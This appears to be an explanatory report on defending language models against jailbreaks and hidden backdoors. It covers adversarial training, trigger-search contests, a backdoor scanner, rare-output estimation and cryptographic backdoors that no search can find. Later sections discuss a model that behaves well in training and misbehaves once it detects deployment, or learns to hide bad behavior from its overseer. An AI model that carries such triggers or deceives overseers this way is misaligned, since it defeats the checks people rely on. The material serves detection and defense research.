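Training on perturbed vectors protects against token attacks. Xhonneux and colleagues found no gain in robustness when they fine-tuned Google's Gemma model the same way without the attacks. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation of this protection for a simplified attention model.

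According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), a 2025 study found theoretically that training on suffixes of a given length protects against suffixes whose length grows as the square of that length. A developer could therefore also reduce the compute needed to train on real tokens by using short suffixes.

Part of the benefit comes from ordinary refusal training, though. On Llama 3 8B, Sheshadri and colleagues cut GCG's success rate from 19.7% to 0.9% with latent training. Refusal training alone cut it to 3.9%, with a ninth of the compute that latent training used. Adding attacks to the training made a bigger difference against PAIR, which succeeded 14.3% of the time after refusal training alone and 3.3% after latent training.

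Results for unfamiliar attacks vary between tests. Xhonneux and colleagues found that PAIR succeeded on 40% of requests against R2D2 and 10% against their own version of Zephyr. The *MixAT* test reversed the order, with PAIR succeeding on 7.5% against R2D2 and 42.5% against the published model from Xhonneux and colleagues. Each test used only 40 requests, but chance alone is unlikely to explain such large gaps.

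*MixAT* combines two kinds of attack in training. It first rephrases a harmful request in ordinary language, which takes little compute, and then perturbs the embeddings of the new wording. On Zephyr, at least one of the test attacks succeeded on 15% of requests after this training, compared with 67.5% to 70% after training on embedding attacks alone. Adding GCG suffixes to the training lowered this to 7.5% but took eight times as much compute. The test used 40 requests, so failures fell from six to three, which could be chance. The model also answered fewer of the safe requests that look dangerous, 56% instead of 74%.

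The *MixAT* experiments go up to Qwen2.5-32B, whereas Xhonneux and colleagues lacked the compute to try models of 70 billion parameters.

### Scaling laws for image classifiers

Researchers have studied adversarial training longer on image classifiers than on language models, and with classifiers they usually attack every training image. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, a training step with the usual attack of ten gradient steps takes nine times as much compute. Attacking every input throughout a language model's pretraining would multiply the compute by about 8 with embedding attacks and by about 86,000 with fresh GCG searches.

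Image classifiers remain easy to fool even after all this computation. The standard test uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and lets the attack change each pixel by about 3% of its range. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 classifiers and fitted a power law to the best accuracy under attack at each level of compute:

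accuracy = 50.86 × (FLOPs)^0.01.

With an exponent of 0.01, ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by only 1.023, which would raise 60% to about 61.4%. Raising 60% to 71%, which other researchers had already achieved with better methods, would take about 20 million times as much compute. The exact multiple is unreliable because the exponent is rounded and the data span only a hundredfold range of compute. Debenedetti and colleagues also fell 3.7 points short of a published result when they tried to reproduce it, and closing that gap with compute alone would take a very large increase.

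Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a more detailed law, in which the loss falls with model size N and the number of training images D but never below a floor E:

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

Researchers used a scaling law for adversarial training to choose better combinations of model size and data, which raised the record accuracy on attacked images from about 71% to 73.7%. The law predicts that accuracy will level off near 90%, which is also about how well people do on these images. Reaching that level would take roughly 10³⁰ FLOPs, about 26,000 times the pretraining compute of Llama 3.1-405B.

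Part of that ceiling comes from invalid test images. Of the 2,629 attacked images that the best model got wrong, GPT-4 and three of the researchers judged 727 invalid because the picture no longer clearly showed the labeled object. Excluding them raises the model's accuracy to 79.5%. The exact number is uncertain because it depends on those judgments, but most of the errors were on images that people could still recognize.

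*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested 36 vision models and found larger gains from size, though against weaker, black-box changes such as masks and image corruption. A tenfold increase in model size cut attack success by 13.4% on average, and a tenfold increase in data cut it by 3.2%. Data quality often mattered more than quantity.

The image results are less encouraging than Canale's finding that adversarial training takes a falling share of pretraining compute. But Canale's target allows a limited search to succeed 10% of the time, while the image scaling laws describe how many errors remain under much more thorough attacks. A developer might therefore reach a modest target with little compute and still need an impractical amount to remove most of the remaining failures. Howe and colleagues found offense-defense slopes below 1 in text classifiers,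 which is consistent with this possibility.

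## Searches for planted triggers and rare outputs

The compute needed to find a jailbreak is a poor guide to the compute needed to find a hidden behavior. A jailbreak search starts with a harmful request and a known target output, and many inputs will produce that output. A developer looking for a hidden goal may not know what the bad output is, or even whether there is one, and only a few inputs may trigger it.

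Not knowing the output is a serious obstacle because the output defines the loss that GCG minimizes. Suppose a model favors one country's companies whenever a conversation mentions a certain treaty. A developer can search for inputs that make this favoritism more likely, but only if they suspect it. A failed search for some other behavior is no evidence that the favoritism is absent.

### A contest with 1,000 planted triggers

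Making a model produce a known output is different from finding the trigger planted for it. The Trojan Detection Challenge 2023, a contest on finding backdoors (also called trojans) at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, scored the two separately. The organizers fine-tuned two Pythia models, with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, to produce 100 hidden outputs, such as a damaging computer command. Each output had 10 triggers.

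According to *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024), participants received the weights of each model before and after the tampering, all 100 outputs, and the triggers for 20 of them. They had to find the 800 triggers for the other 80 outputs.

According to *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024), the elicitation score compares what the model writes after a submitted trigger with the hidden output, and the recall score compares the submitted triggers with the planted ones. Both use BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences two texts share. A recall of 17% doesn't mean that a team found 17% of the triggers, because unrelated sentences share some words by chance.

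The table gives scores for the smaller model. The score for random sentences comes from *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), and the others come from Maloyan and colleagues.

| Method | Recall of planted triggers | Elicitation of hidden outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Random sentences similar to the known triggers | 14% | not reported |
| UAT, an older gradient-guided search | 13.1% | 3.0% |
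| ARCA, another token search | 7.7% | 35.8% |
| GCG, published code | 10.9% | 6.8% |
| GCG, winning team's version | 16.7% | 98.7% |

Results on the 6.9-billion-parameter model were much the same. Straznickas and colleagues came first on the final leaderboard for the smaller model and second on the one for the larger, with elicitation scores of 97% and 98%. No team at either size had a recall above 17%. Anshuman Suri also reports elicitation close to 100% in *My submission to the TDC Trojan Detection Challenge*, where extra searching raised recall only from about 13% to 16%. Elicitation was near its maximum at both sizes and recall was near chance, so the contest can't show whether either task gets harder as models grow.

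The organizers had trained the models to resist standard searches, which probably explains why the published GCG code did so badly at elicitation. Straznickas and colleagues changed the loss to put more weight on the least likely token of the output, where the model was most likely to go wrong. They also tuned GCG's settings, which cut the average search from 120 seconds to 17 on one A100 GPU.

This speedup made it possible to complete a full entry within the 48 A100-hours that the rules allowed. Participants submitted 20 triggers for each of the 80 outputs, or 1,600 in total. At 120 seconds each, 1,600 searches would take 53 hours, but at 17 seconds they take less than 8. If the 17 seconds apply to the smaller model, and the GPU runs at 40% of its peak speed, all 1,600 searches use about 0.1% of that model's pretraining compute.

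### Why the searches missed the planted triggers

Far more strings than the planted triggers can produce a hidden output. Pythia's vocabulary allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token strings. If only one in 10³⁰ of them produced a particular output, 10¹⁷ strings would still work, compared with 10 planted triggers. GCG's loss measures only how likely the output is, so it does not favor a planted trigger over any other string that works.

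The planted triggers often had better strings nearby. When Straznickas and colleagues started GCG from known triggers, it moved to a better string about two-thirds of the time in the smaller model and 94.5% of the time in an earlier practice version of the model. Maloyan and colleagues tried several other loss functions, but none singled out the planted triggers.

Unplanned triggers also appear in other backdoored models. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger could set off harmful responses. In *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025) add a separate check after the search, using rephrased prompts and small perturbations to tell planted triggers from other strings with similar effects.

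Eliciting an output doesn't prove that a model has a backdoor. The search algorithms in *Claudini* made ordinary models produce strings of random tokens that nobody had planted. The trigger is more useful to a developer than the output because it shows when the behavior will occur in normal use. It also helps in removing the backdoor, since Canale found that safety training without the trigger usually left a backdoor in place.

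Straznickas and colleagues unexpectedly found that starting from the trigger for one output greatly sped up the search for an unrelated output, which sometimes took only one to three steps. Suri noticed that other hidden outputs appeared partway through a search. A developer who had found one backdoor might therefore find others quickly, at least in a model with as many backdoors as these had.

Real cases would be harder than the contest. A developer would probably have no list of hidden outputs, no sample triggers and no untampered copy of the model, and an attacker might use cryptography to make the trigger impossible to find.

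### One in a billion

Random sampling is the simplest alternative to a guided search. It needs a way to recognize the bad behavior but no loss function. If the behavior occurs on a fraction p of inputs, finding it takes 1/p random samples on average, so a one-in-a-billion behavior takes about a billion.

If a behavior occurs on average once per billion samples, a billion samples have a 63% chance of including it at least once, and a 95% chance takes about 3 billion. Measuring its frequency to within about 10% would take roughly 100 occurrences, or 100 billion samples.

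A billion forward passes of 100 tokens each take 2×10¹¹N FLOPs for a model with N parameters, about as much as 3,900 GCG searches at the original settings. For a model trained on 18 trillion tokens, this is 0.2% of pretraining compute. Finding a one-in-a-trillion behavior in the same model would take nearly twice its pretraining compute.

As with GCG, model size cancels out of these shares. When two models are trained on the same amount of data, the share is larger for the larger model only if the behavior is rarer in that model.

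A fixed trigger can be far rarer than one in a billion. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a particular string of five tokens would begin about one in 3×10²³ uniformly random texts. Sampling ordinary language would improve the odds of finding a natural phrase, but not an arbitrary code word.

### Estimating rare outputs in small transformers

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested ways to estimate the probability of a rare output with far fewer samples than random sampling needs. They estimated how likely a model was to rank a particular token first, using transformers with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of random input, such as English words or pieces of Python code.

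The researchers ran each model on 4.3 billion random inputs of each kind to get reference probabilities. They then chose up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method had a budget of about 65,000 samples. Plain sampling with that budget has only a one-in-15,000 chance of producing a one-in-a-billion output.

Two of the methods use importance sampling, which means drawing inputs that make the target more likely and then correcting for the bias:

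probability = average of [p(x) / q(x)] × hit(x), over inputs x drawn from q.

Here p(x) is the input's original probability, q(x) is its probability under the biased sampling, and hit(x) is 1 if the model produces the target and 0 otherwise. If the program draws an input 10,000 times as often as it would normally occur, a hit on that input counts as 1/10,000 of a hit.

Both methods use gradients to choose the bias. The simpler one adjusts each token position separately. The other takes a random walk, replacing one token at a time in a way adapted from GCG, so it can find tokens that work only in combination.

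The other two methods extrapolate from ordinary samples and don't need to find an input that produces the target. One fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. The other splits each sample's final activation vector into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. About 65,000 samples give 4.3 billion combinations, and the estimate is the share of combinations that would produce the target. This method works only if the two parts vary independently.

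Wu and Hilton scored each estimate with the loss r − ln r − 1, where r is the reference probability divided by the estimate. A perfect estimate has a loss of 0. The table gives the average loss over the eight kinds of input. Plain sampling almost never produces the target, so its row gives the loss for the best constant guess.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
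| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Recombined activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Gradients, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Gradients, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The gradient-guided methods did best at every size, but their estimates were still rough. A method would get a loss of 1.48 if every estimate were about 4 times too low or 11 times too high. The reference probabilities were also uncertain for the rarest outputs, because 4.3 billion samples contain only about four occurrences of a one-in-a-billion output.

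The random walk was about as accurate with four layers as with one, but the method that adjusts positions separately became less accurate with more layers. Wu and Hilton think larger models depend more on combinations of tokens. Three model sizes are too few to establish a trend, and even the largest model is tiny, with roughly 13 million parameters, not counting the tables that convert tokens to and from vectors.

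Comparing the methods at equal budgets per target also understates how much compute the gradient methods need. The gradient methods require new samples for each target token, while recombination used the same samples for all 256. Testing all 256 targets therefore took about 65,000 samples with recombination and at least 17 million with the gradient methods, which also needed backward passes. This difference would matter to a developer with many outputs to check.

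Wu and Hilton still see promise in extrapolation because it could work where search is infeasible. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function that scrambles its input. Finding an input that produces a chosen output would take an impossible amount of compute, but the output's probability is easy to estimate by treating the function as random.

All four methods require the developer to specify the behavior in advance. Wu and Hilton tested only single-token outputs, but a hidden goal would more likely show up in a long answer or a series of actions.

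### Triggers that leak from the model

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a different approach, a Microsoft scanner that looks for the trigger in training data the model has memorized. The scanner uses no gradients and does not need to know the trigger in advance. It works in four steps.

1. The program gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue. It does this with 510 combinations of sampling settings and random seeds. Backdoored models often reproduce the examples that planted the backdoor, including the trigger.
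2. It groups similar outputs and extracts the fragments that recur in the largest group.
3. It takes strings of 2, 5 and 10 tokens from these fragments and places each before a few ordinary prompts. A string scores well if the model processes it almost separately from the prompt, becomes more certain of its reply, and departs from its usual answer.
4. It tests the ten best strings on more prompts and reports a backdoor if any of them changes the replies enough.

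The researchers tested 41 models that answer any prompt containing the trigger with the same hostile sentence. They planted the backdoor in 39 themselves and downloaded the other two. The scanner found a working trigger in 36 of the 41, or 88%. In the table, the leak rate is how often the planted trigger appeared in the text from step 1. The last column counts the models whose top candidate was at least 95% similar to the planted trigger.

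| Model | Parameters | Leak rate | Backdoors detected | Close match to planted trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million | 72% | 5 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen | 1.5 billion | 80% | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | about 4 billion | 54% | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | not reported | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 68% | 10 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
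| OpenHermes | 13 billion | not reported | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 14 billion | 95% | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Neither detection nor leakage shows a clear trend with model size. Three of the five misses happened because the scanner chose pieces of the hidden output as its candidates, and the other two because the trigger wasn't among the fragments from step 2.

As in the contest, a string can set off a backdoor without being the planted trigger. On two of the Llama 3.1 models, the top candidate was less than 10% similar to the planted trigger but worked every time. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that parts of a trigger often work too. In Gemma 3, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. This makes backdoors easier to detect, but the original trigger may remain unknown even after a backdoor is detected.

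The scanner also detected five of six models that write insecure code when the prompt gives a certain year. This task needed a separate test in step 4 to check the code for known weaknesses. The scanner can therefore search for candidates without a description of the hidden behavior, but someone still has to choose a test that would detect it.

None of the 13 clean models produced a false alarm. With so few models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%, which would be a problem for anyone scanning thousands of mostly clean models.

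### The compute for one scan

Bullwinkel and colleagues report no compute totals, but their settings allow a rough estimate. If each of the 510 outputs is 500 tokens long, generating them takes about 5×10⁵N FLOPs. Scoring 1,000 candidate strings on three prompts, at about 40 tokens each, adds 2.4×10⁵N, and the final test adds much less. The total is under 2% of the compute for one 500-step GCG search, and would be about 6% with 10,000 candidates.

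A scan with 1,000 candidates would take about one hundred-millionth of the pretraining compute of an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens. The scanner used the same 510 combinations at every model size, so this fraction should not rise for larger models unless they leak less.

An earlier scanner, which tries to reconstruct the hidden output instead of the trigger, did not finish within 24 hours on the 270-million-parameter Gemma models but did finish on the much larger Llama models. Its running time grows with vocabulary size, so parameter count alone doesn't determine how long a scan takes.

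These low figures depend on the model having memorized its poisoned examples. In the hostile-sentence experiments, about half of the 2,600 fine-tuning examples contained the same trigger, so the models had many chances to learn it. If a hidden goal emerged from ordinary training, there might be no such examples for the model to leak. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) warns that the scanner works best when the hidden response is fixed and may miss other types of backdoor.

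### Triggers based on meaning

A trigger can also be a topic or situation, so there may be no single string to recover. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind Microsoft's scanner on a model whose trigger was a user's obsession with a fictional franchise. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one related to the backdoor, and it was an ordinary question about a Harry Potter book that would not have activated it. The paper's own detection score ranked that question second, which could point a developer toward the subject, but the texts ranked first and third were meaningless strings of numbers and arithmetic.

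In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover this kind of trigger from a model's activations when the hidden response was known. They trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to give a fixed reply to prompts about certain subjects, such as fruit. Their simplest method computes what change in the activations would make that reply more likely. It then compares that change with a catalog of labeled features, which are patterns in the activations that correspond to recognizable subjects. This takes one backward pass per prompt, far less compute than a GCG search.

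Their methods recovered the triggers in all three of these models. In a blind test on one of them, the searcher knew only the reply and worked out that the trigger combined astrology with prophetic language.

The methods failed in more realistic cases. One model had learned from invented documents that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas. The researchers could make it give this warning by changing its activations, but they could not tell from the changes that peanuts were the trigger. Methods that did not use the known response failed even on the fruit model, the simplest of the three.

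## Backdoors built to defeat any affordable search

A designer who can set a model's weights directly can use cryptography to plant a trigger that no feasible search will find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) proved this for classifiers under standard cryptographic assumptions. This is the worst case for a developer who relies on search, because the compute needed depends on the length of a secret key, not the size of the model. However, ordinary training may be unable to produce this kind of backdoor.

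### Easy to check and infeasible to forge

The idea comes from digital signatures, which software companies use to show that an update is theirs. The signer has a secret key that produces a signature for any message, and publishes another key that anyone can use to check the signature. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature, even after seeing signatures on many other messages.

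The backdoored model treats part of each input as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives whatever output the attacker chose, and otherwise it behaves normally. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company could keep the secret key and tell paying customers how to alter minor details, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the bank always approves the loan.

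GCG can't find such a trigger, because it relies on some wrong suffixes being closer to working than others. A signature check rejects a nearly valid signature just as it rejects a random one, so the gradient doesn't show which changes would bring a suffix closer to working. The proof also covers every other efficient algorithm, known or unknown, where "efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key length. Like most of modern cryptography, the proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

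A common standard is 128 bits of security, which means the best known attack takes about 2¹²⁸, or 3.4×10³⁸, attempts. Pretraining Llama 3.1-405B took about 3.8×10²⁵ FLOPs. Even if each attempt took a single FLOP, the search would need 9 trillion times that much compute. If each attempt ran the model on a 100-token text, the search would need 7×10²⁶ times the pretraining compute.

A developer can't catch up with the attacker by using more compute, because each extra bit of security doubles the work of the search but adds little to the work of checking a signature. Ten more bits cancel out a thousandfold increase in the developer's compute. The check also fits easily inside a model. Goldwasser and colleagues show that some signature checks need only four layers, so they add no depth to a network that already has at least four.

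### What the proofs cover

Goldwasser and colleagues prove separate results for testers with black-box and white-box access, using two different kinds of backdoor.

| | Signature backdoor | Random-feature backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | any classifier | networks with one hidden layer of random, untrained weights |
| What the attacker controls | the finished model | only the random numbers used in training |
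| Tester with black-box access | can't tell the model from the original | can't tell the model from a clean one |
| Tester with white-box access | can't find a trigger, but might notice the signature check | can't tell the model from a clean one |
| Someone who has seen a trigger | can't make another | can make one for any input |

The signature backdoor is more relevant to input search, because even a tester who has all the weights can't find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. But the backdoor isn't designed to hide the signature check itself. A developer who understood the weights well enough might recognize the check and discard the model without finding a trigger.

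No efficient test can detect the random-feature backdoor, assuming that well-studied mathematical problems are hard, but the proof covers only very simple networks. In these networks, the first layer's weights are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the output layer. The attacker draws the random weights from a doctored distribution that no efficient test can distinguish from the proper one. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* attributes the focus on relatively simple models to the demands of mathematical rigor. Other researchers later extended the result to larger networks, but only by assuming that developers scramble the code of every model before release, including those without backdoors.

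Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether one backdoor could combine both sets of guarantees and whether the random-feature backdoor would survive if the owner later trained the whole network.

Further training would not remove most versions of the signature backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can rebuild any network with one extra layer so that it gives the same outputs and gradient descent never changes its weights. An owner would notice if fine-tuning had no effect, but an attacker could presumably avoid this by protecting only the part that holds the backdoor.

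The results also limit what an auditor can certify. Suppose a training method produced classifiers that no small change to the input could fool. If an attacker can plant an undetectable backdoor in a classifier trained this way, the backdoored classifier will look exactly like a robust one, even though every input has a small change that fools it. No efficient test of the finished model could then show that it is robust.

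One defense that needs no search is to add random noise to several copies of each input and average the model's answers, which cancels out the effect of input changes smaller than the noise. But an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a backdoor that uses larger changes.

### A model that waits for the factors of a large number

A trigger can be infeasible to find even if nobody holds a secret key. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gives the example of a model that behaves well until its input contains the solution to an unsolved puzzle, such as the factors of RSA-2048, a published 2,048-bit number that is the product of two unknown primes. The model can check a proposed solution with one multiplication. A developer might understand exactly what the model does and still be unable to write an input that makes it misbehave. If someone later publishes the factors,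 inputs that contain them will make the model misbehave.

The largest number in the RSA series with known factors is RSA-260, which has only 862 bits. Eric Lu factored it on September 3, 2026, according to PrimePages' *50286...78379 (130-digits)* (2026). The previous record had stood since February 2020. Cook, in *New RSA number factored*, puts the security of an 862-bit number at 74 bits and that of a 2,048-bit number at 107. Factoring RSA-2048 would therefore take 2³³, or about 8.6 billion, times as much work as factoring RSA-260.

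Christiano's response is to make the search easier. Instead of a complete input, the searcher has to produce only a description of one, such as "a text that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Evan Hubinger developed this proposal in 2019 under the name relaxed adversarial training. For any description, the chance that the model misbehaves on an input it meets in use is at least

P(description fits the input) × P(model misbehaves, given that the description fits).

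The probability that an input fits a description, multiplied by the model's failure rate on such inputs, can't exceed the model's overall failure rate. The two are equal if the description covers every input on which the model misbehaves. Training penalizes the model according to the largest such product the searcher can find. Suppose one input in a billion will contain the factors that trigger the backdoor, and the model would misbehave on 99% of those inputs. A service that handles 10 billion inputs a year should then expect about ten failures a year, and the developer can calculate this without factoring anything.

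The second probability is the hard one to estimate, because nobody can run the model on an input that nobody can write. Hubinger would have a more capable version of the model, with human help at least at first, examine the original's internal workings and judge what it would do. He therefore regards transparency, the ability to understand a model from the inside, as the core problem. A good model has to exist, and the developer has to be able to verify that it is good. Hubinger considers verification the hardest condition to meet.

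Critics of the proposal point out that a model could implement the factor check in a scrambled form. Telling whether two circuits compute the same function takes too much compute in general, so the overseer might never find the right description. There may also be no input that fits a description. For example, Hubinger describes a model that waits for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and in 2019 nobody knew whether such a proof existed.

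Another objection is that penalizing whatever the overseer finds could teach a model to hide its bad behavior. Hubinger accepts this risk but thinks it is manageable, because the check only has to work until a model starts trying to deceive its overseer. If training prevents deception from arising, the overseer never has to detect a model that is already good at it.

A developer could also search the model's internal states. If some of the activations record whether the factors are present, changing them might make the model act as if it had seen the factors. Latent adversarial training is a practical method of this kind. Activation attacks often produce states that no input could cause. This is usually a weakness, but here it lets the developer skip the factoring. However, the search risks penalizing harmless models. For example, a model that can predict how a hostile AI would behave might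 need only a small internal change to behave that way.

### Why training may be unable to install such a backdoor

The designers of cryptographic backdoors have all bypassed ordinary training in some way. Draguns and colleagues extended the idea to transformer language models in *Unelicitable backdoors via cryptographic transformer circuits* (2024). According to Kaneko's *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), they build cryptographic functions directly into the model's weights, aiming to prevent even someone who has the weights from triggering the hidden behavior.

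Most backdoors in language models instead come from poisoned training data. The attacker adds examples that pair the trigger with the unwanted response. Kaneko proves that this method can't give the attacker a cryptographic advantage over a defender who has similar examples. If the trained model reliably recognizes triggers it did not see in training, the training procedure has learned the trigger rule from examples. A defender with as many labeled examples can run the same procedure and learn the same rule. The attacker therefore can't use poisoning to plant a rule that is too hard to learn from examples.

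Kaneko tested this on four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. The easy rule depended on whether the number at one secret position was at least 512. The hard rule depended on whether the sum of all 16 numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. The attacker and the defender each trained a model on the same number of labeled examples, including up to 10,000 triggers.

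| Rule | Attacker's accuracy on new inputs | Defender's accuracy on new inputs | Attacker's accuracy on training inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% | 90–94% |
| Sixteen secret weights | 50–51% | 48–51% | 82–87% |

Random guessing is right 50% of the time. With the hard rule, the attacker's models memorized most of their training examples but learned nothing that worked on new ones, and the defender's models did no better. Both rules were secret, so secrecy alone did not protect the backdoor.

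In the experiment, ordinary fine-tuning failed on one rule of a kind related to cryptography. The rule uses only 16 numbers, making it far smaller than anything used for real security. Kaneko attributes the failure to gradient descent needing partial progress to follow when this rule offers almost none, which is the same reason GCG can't find a signature.

The theorem is little help to a developer who has no examples of the trigger, because it assumes the defender starts with as many labeled examples as the attacker used. Kaneko also tried getting examples from an existing trigger search that was given the hidden response. This worked when the trigger was one or two strings, but when it required ten strings at once, the defender usually failed to reconstruct the rule from 10,000 examples.

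Reconstructing a rule also doesn't guarantee finding an input that satisfies it. For example, anyone can check a digital signature with the published key, but that doesn't help them forge one. Kaneko's theorem therefore leaves open whether poisoned data could install a learnable rule whose triggers are infeasible to produce. A defender who reconstructed such a rule could block triggers as they arrived, but could not generate them for adversarial training.

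The theorem doesn't apply to Christiano's factoring example either. Nobody could train a model on examples of that trigger, because nobody knows the factors. The worry is about a model that can already multiply and chooses its own trigger. The theorem also doesn't cover models that use an outside program to check for the trigger. AI agents can often run code, so an agent might verify a signature or multiply two large numbers without having learned to do either itself.

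### Checking each input as it arrives

A developer who can't find a trigger in advance may still recognize it when a user sends it. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study this defense as a game about functions with yes-or-no outputs.

1. The attacker chooses an original function and the distribution of its inputs.
2. A random draw from that distribution picks the trigger.
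3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function, which must answer differently on the trigger but may disagree with the original on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to tell which.

If the defender has unlimited compute, the chance of losing is roughly proportional to ε × d, where ε is the fraction of inputs the backdoor changes and d is the VC dimension. The VC dimension measures how flexible a class of functions is by the largest number of inputs on which its functions can produce every possible combination of answers. If d is a million, the constants in the proof imply that the defender wins more than 98% of the time against a backdoor that changes one input in a billion, but may do no better than guessing against one that changes one in a million.

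The defender wins by relearning the function several times, each time training a new function on the suspect function's outputs for a fresh, small random sample of inputs. Each new function will probably not pick up the backdoor, because its sample is unlikely to include any altered inputs. If most of the new functions disagree with the suspect one on the suspicious input, that input is probably a trigger.

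Christiano and colleagues prove that every efficiently learnable class of functions is also efficiently defendable. Their general method relearns the function repeatedly, and the constants in the proof require more than 900 rounds for 99% confidence. That would be impractical for a language model if each round resembled a training run.

For some functions, however, defense takes less compute than learning. A decision tree checks one bit of the input at a time, and each result determines the next step. A change that affects very few inputs must come after a long series of checks, so the defender only has to count the checks made on the suspicious input. In a tree with 1,000 end points, a random input has less than a one-in-a-million chance of needing 30 or more checks. Counting them takes no more work than running the tree once. The proof assumes that every input is equally likely.

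The defense fails against an attacker who can choose any circuit of practical size. Christiano and colleagues prove this under the assumptions that one-way functions exist and that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. The attacker scrambles both the original and the backdoored function, and no efficient defender can then tell a trigger from an ordinary input. The proof does not show that ordinary training would ever produce such a circuit.

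Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for a model that cooperates during training and misbehaves once it detects signs that training is over. They point out an important difference between the two cases: their attacker must make the backdoor work for a randomly chosen trigger, whereas a trained model's trigger would depend on its architecture and data. Relearning is a doubtful defense against such a model, because the learning process that produced the hidden behavior could produce it again.

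They have more hope for defenses that inspect how a model reaches its answer, as the question count does for decision trees. Few such defenses exist, and simple ones can fail. For logical formulas, an obvious defense would be to flag any input that causes an unusual combination of signals inside the formula. Thomas Read found a formula with a backdoor on a single input that this test would miss, because each possible combination of signals occurs at each part of the formula at least an eighth of the time.

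A developer also has the training data and a full record of training, which the defender in the game lacks. In the proof about scrambled circuits, a defender who knew the key used to build the function could easily spot the trigger. Nobody has proved that a training record would be as useful for a real network. Christiano and colleagues also leave open whether an efficient defender without such a record could win the original game if the attacker were limited to shallow circuits, whose depth grows only as the logarithm of the input's length.
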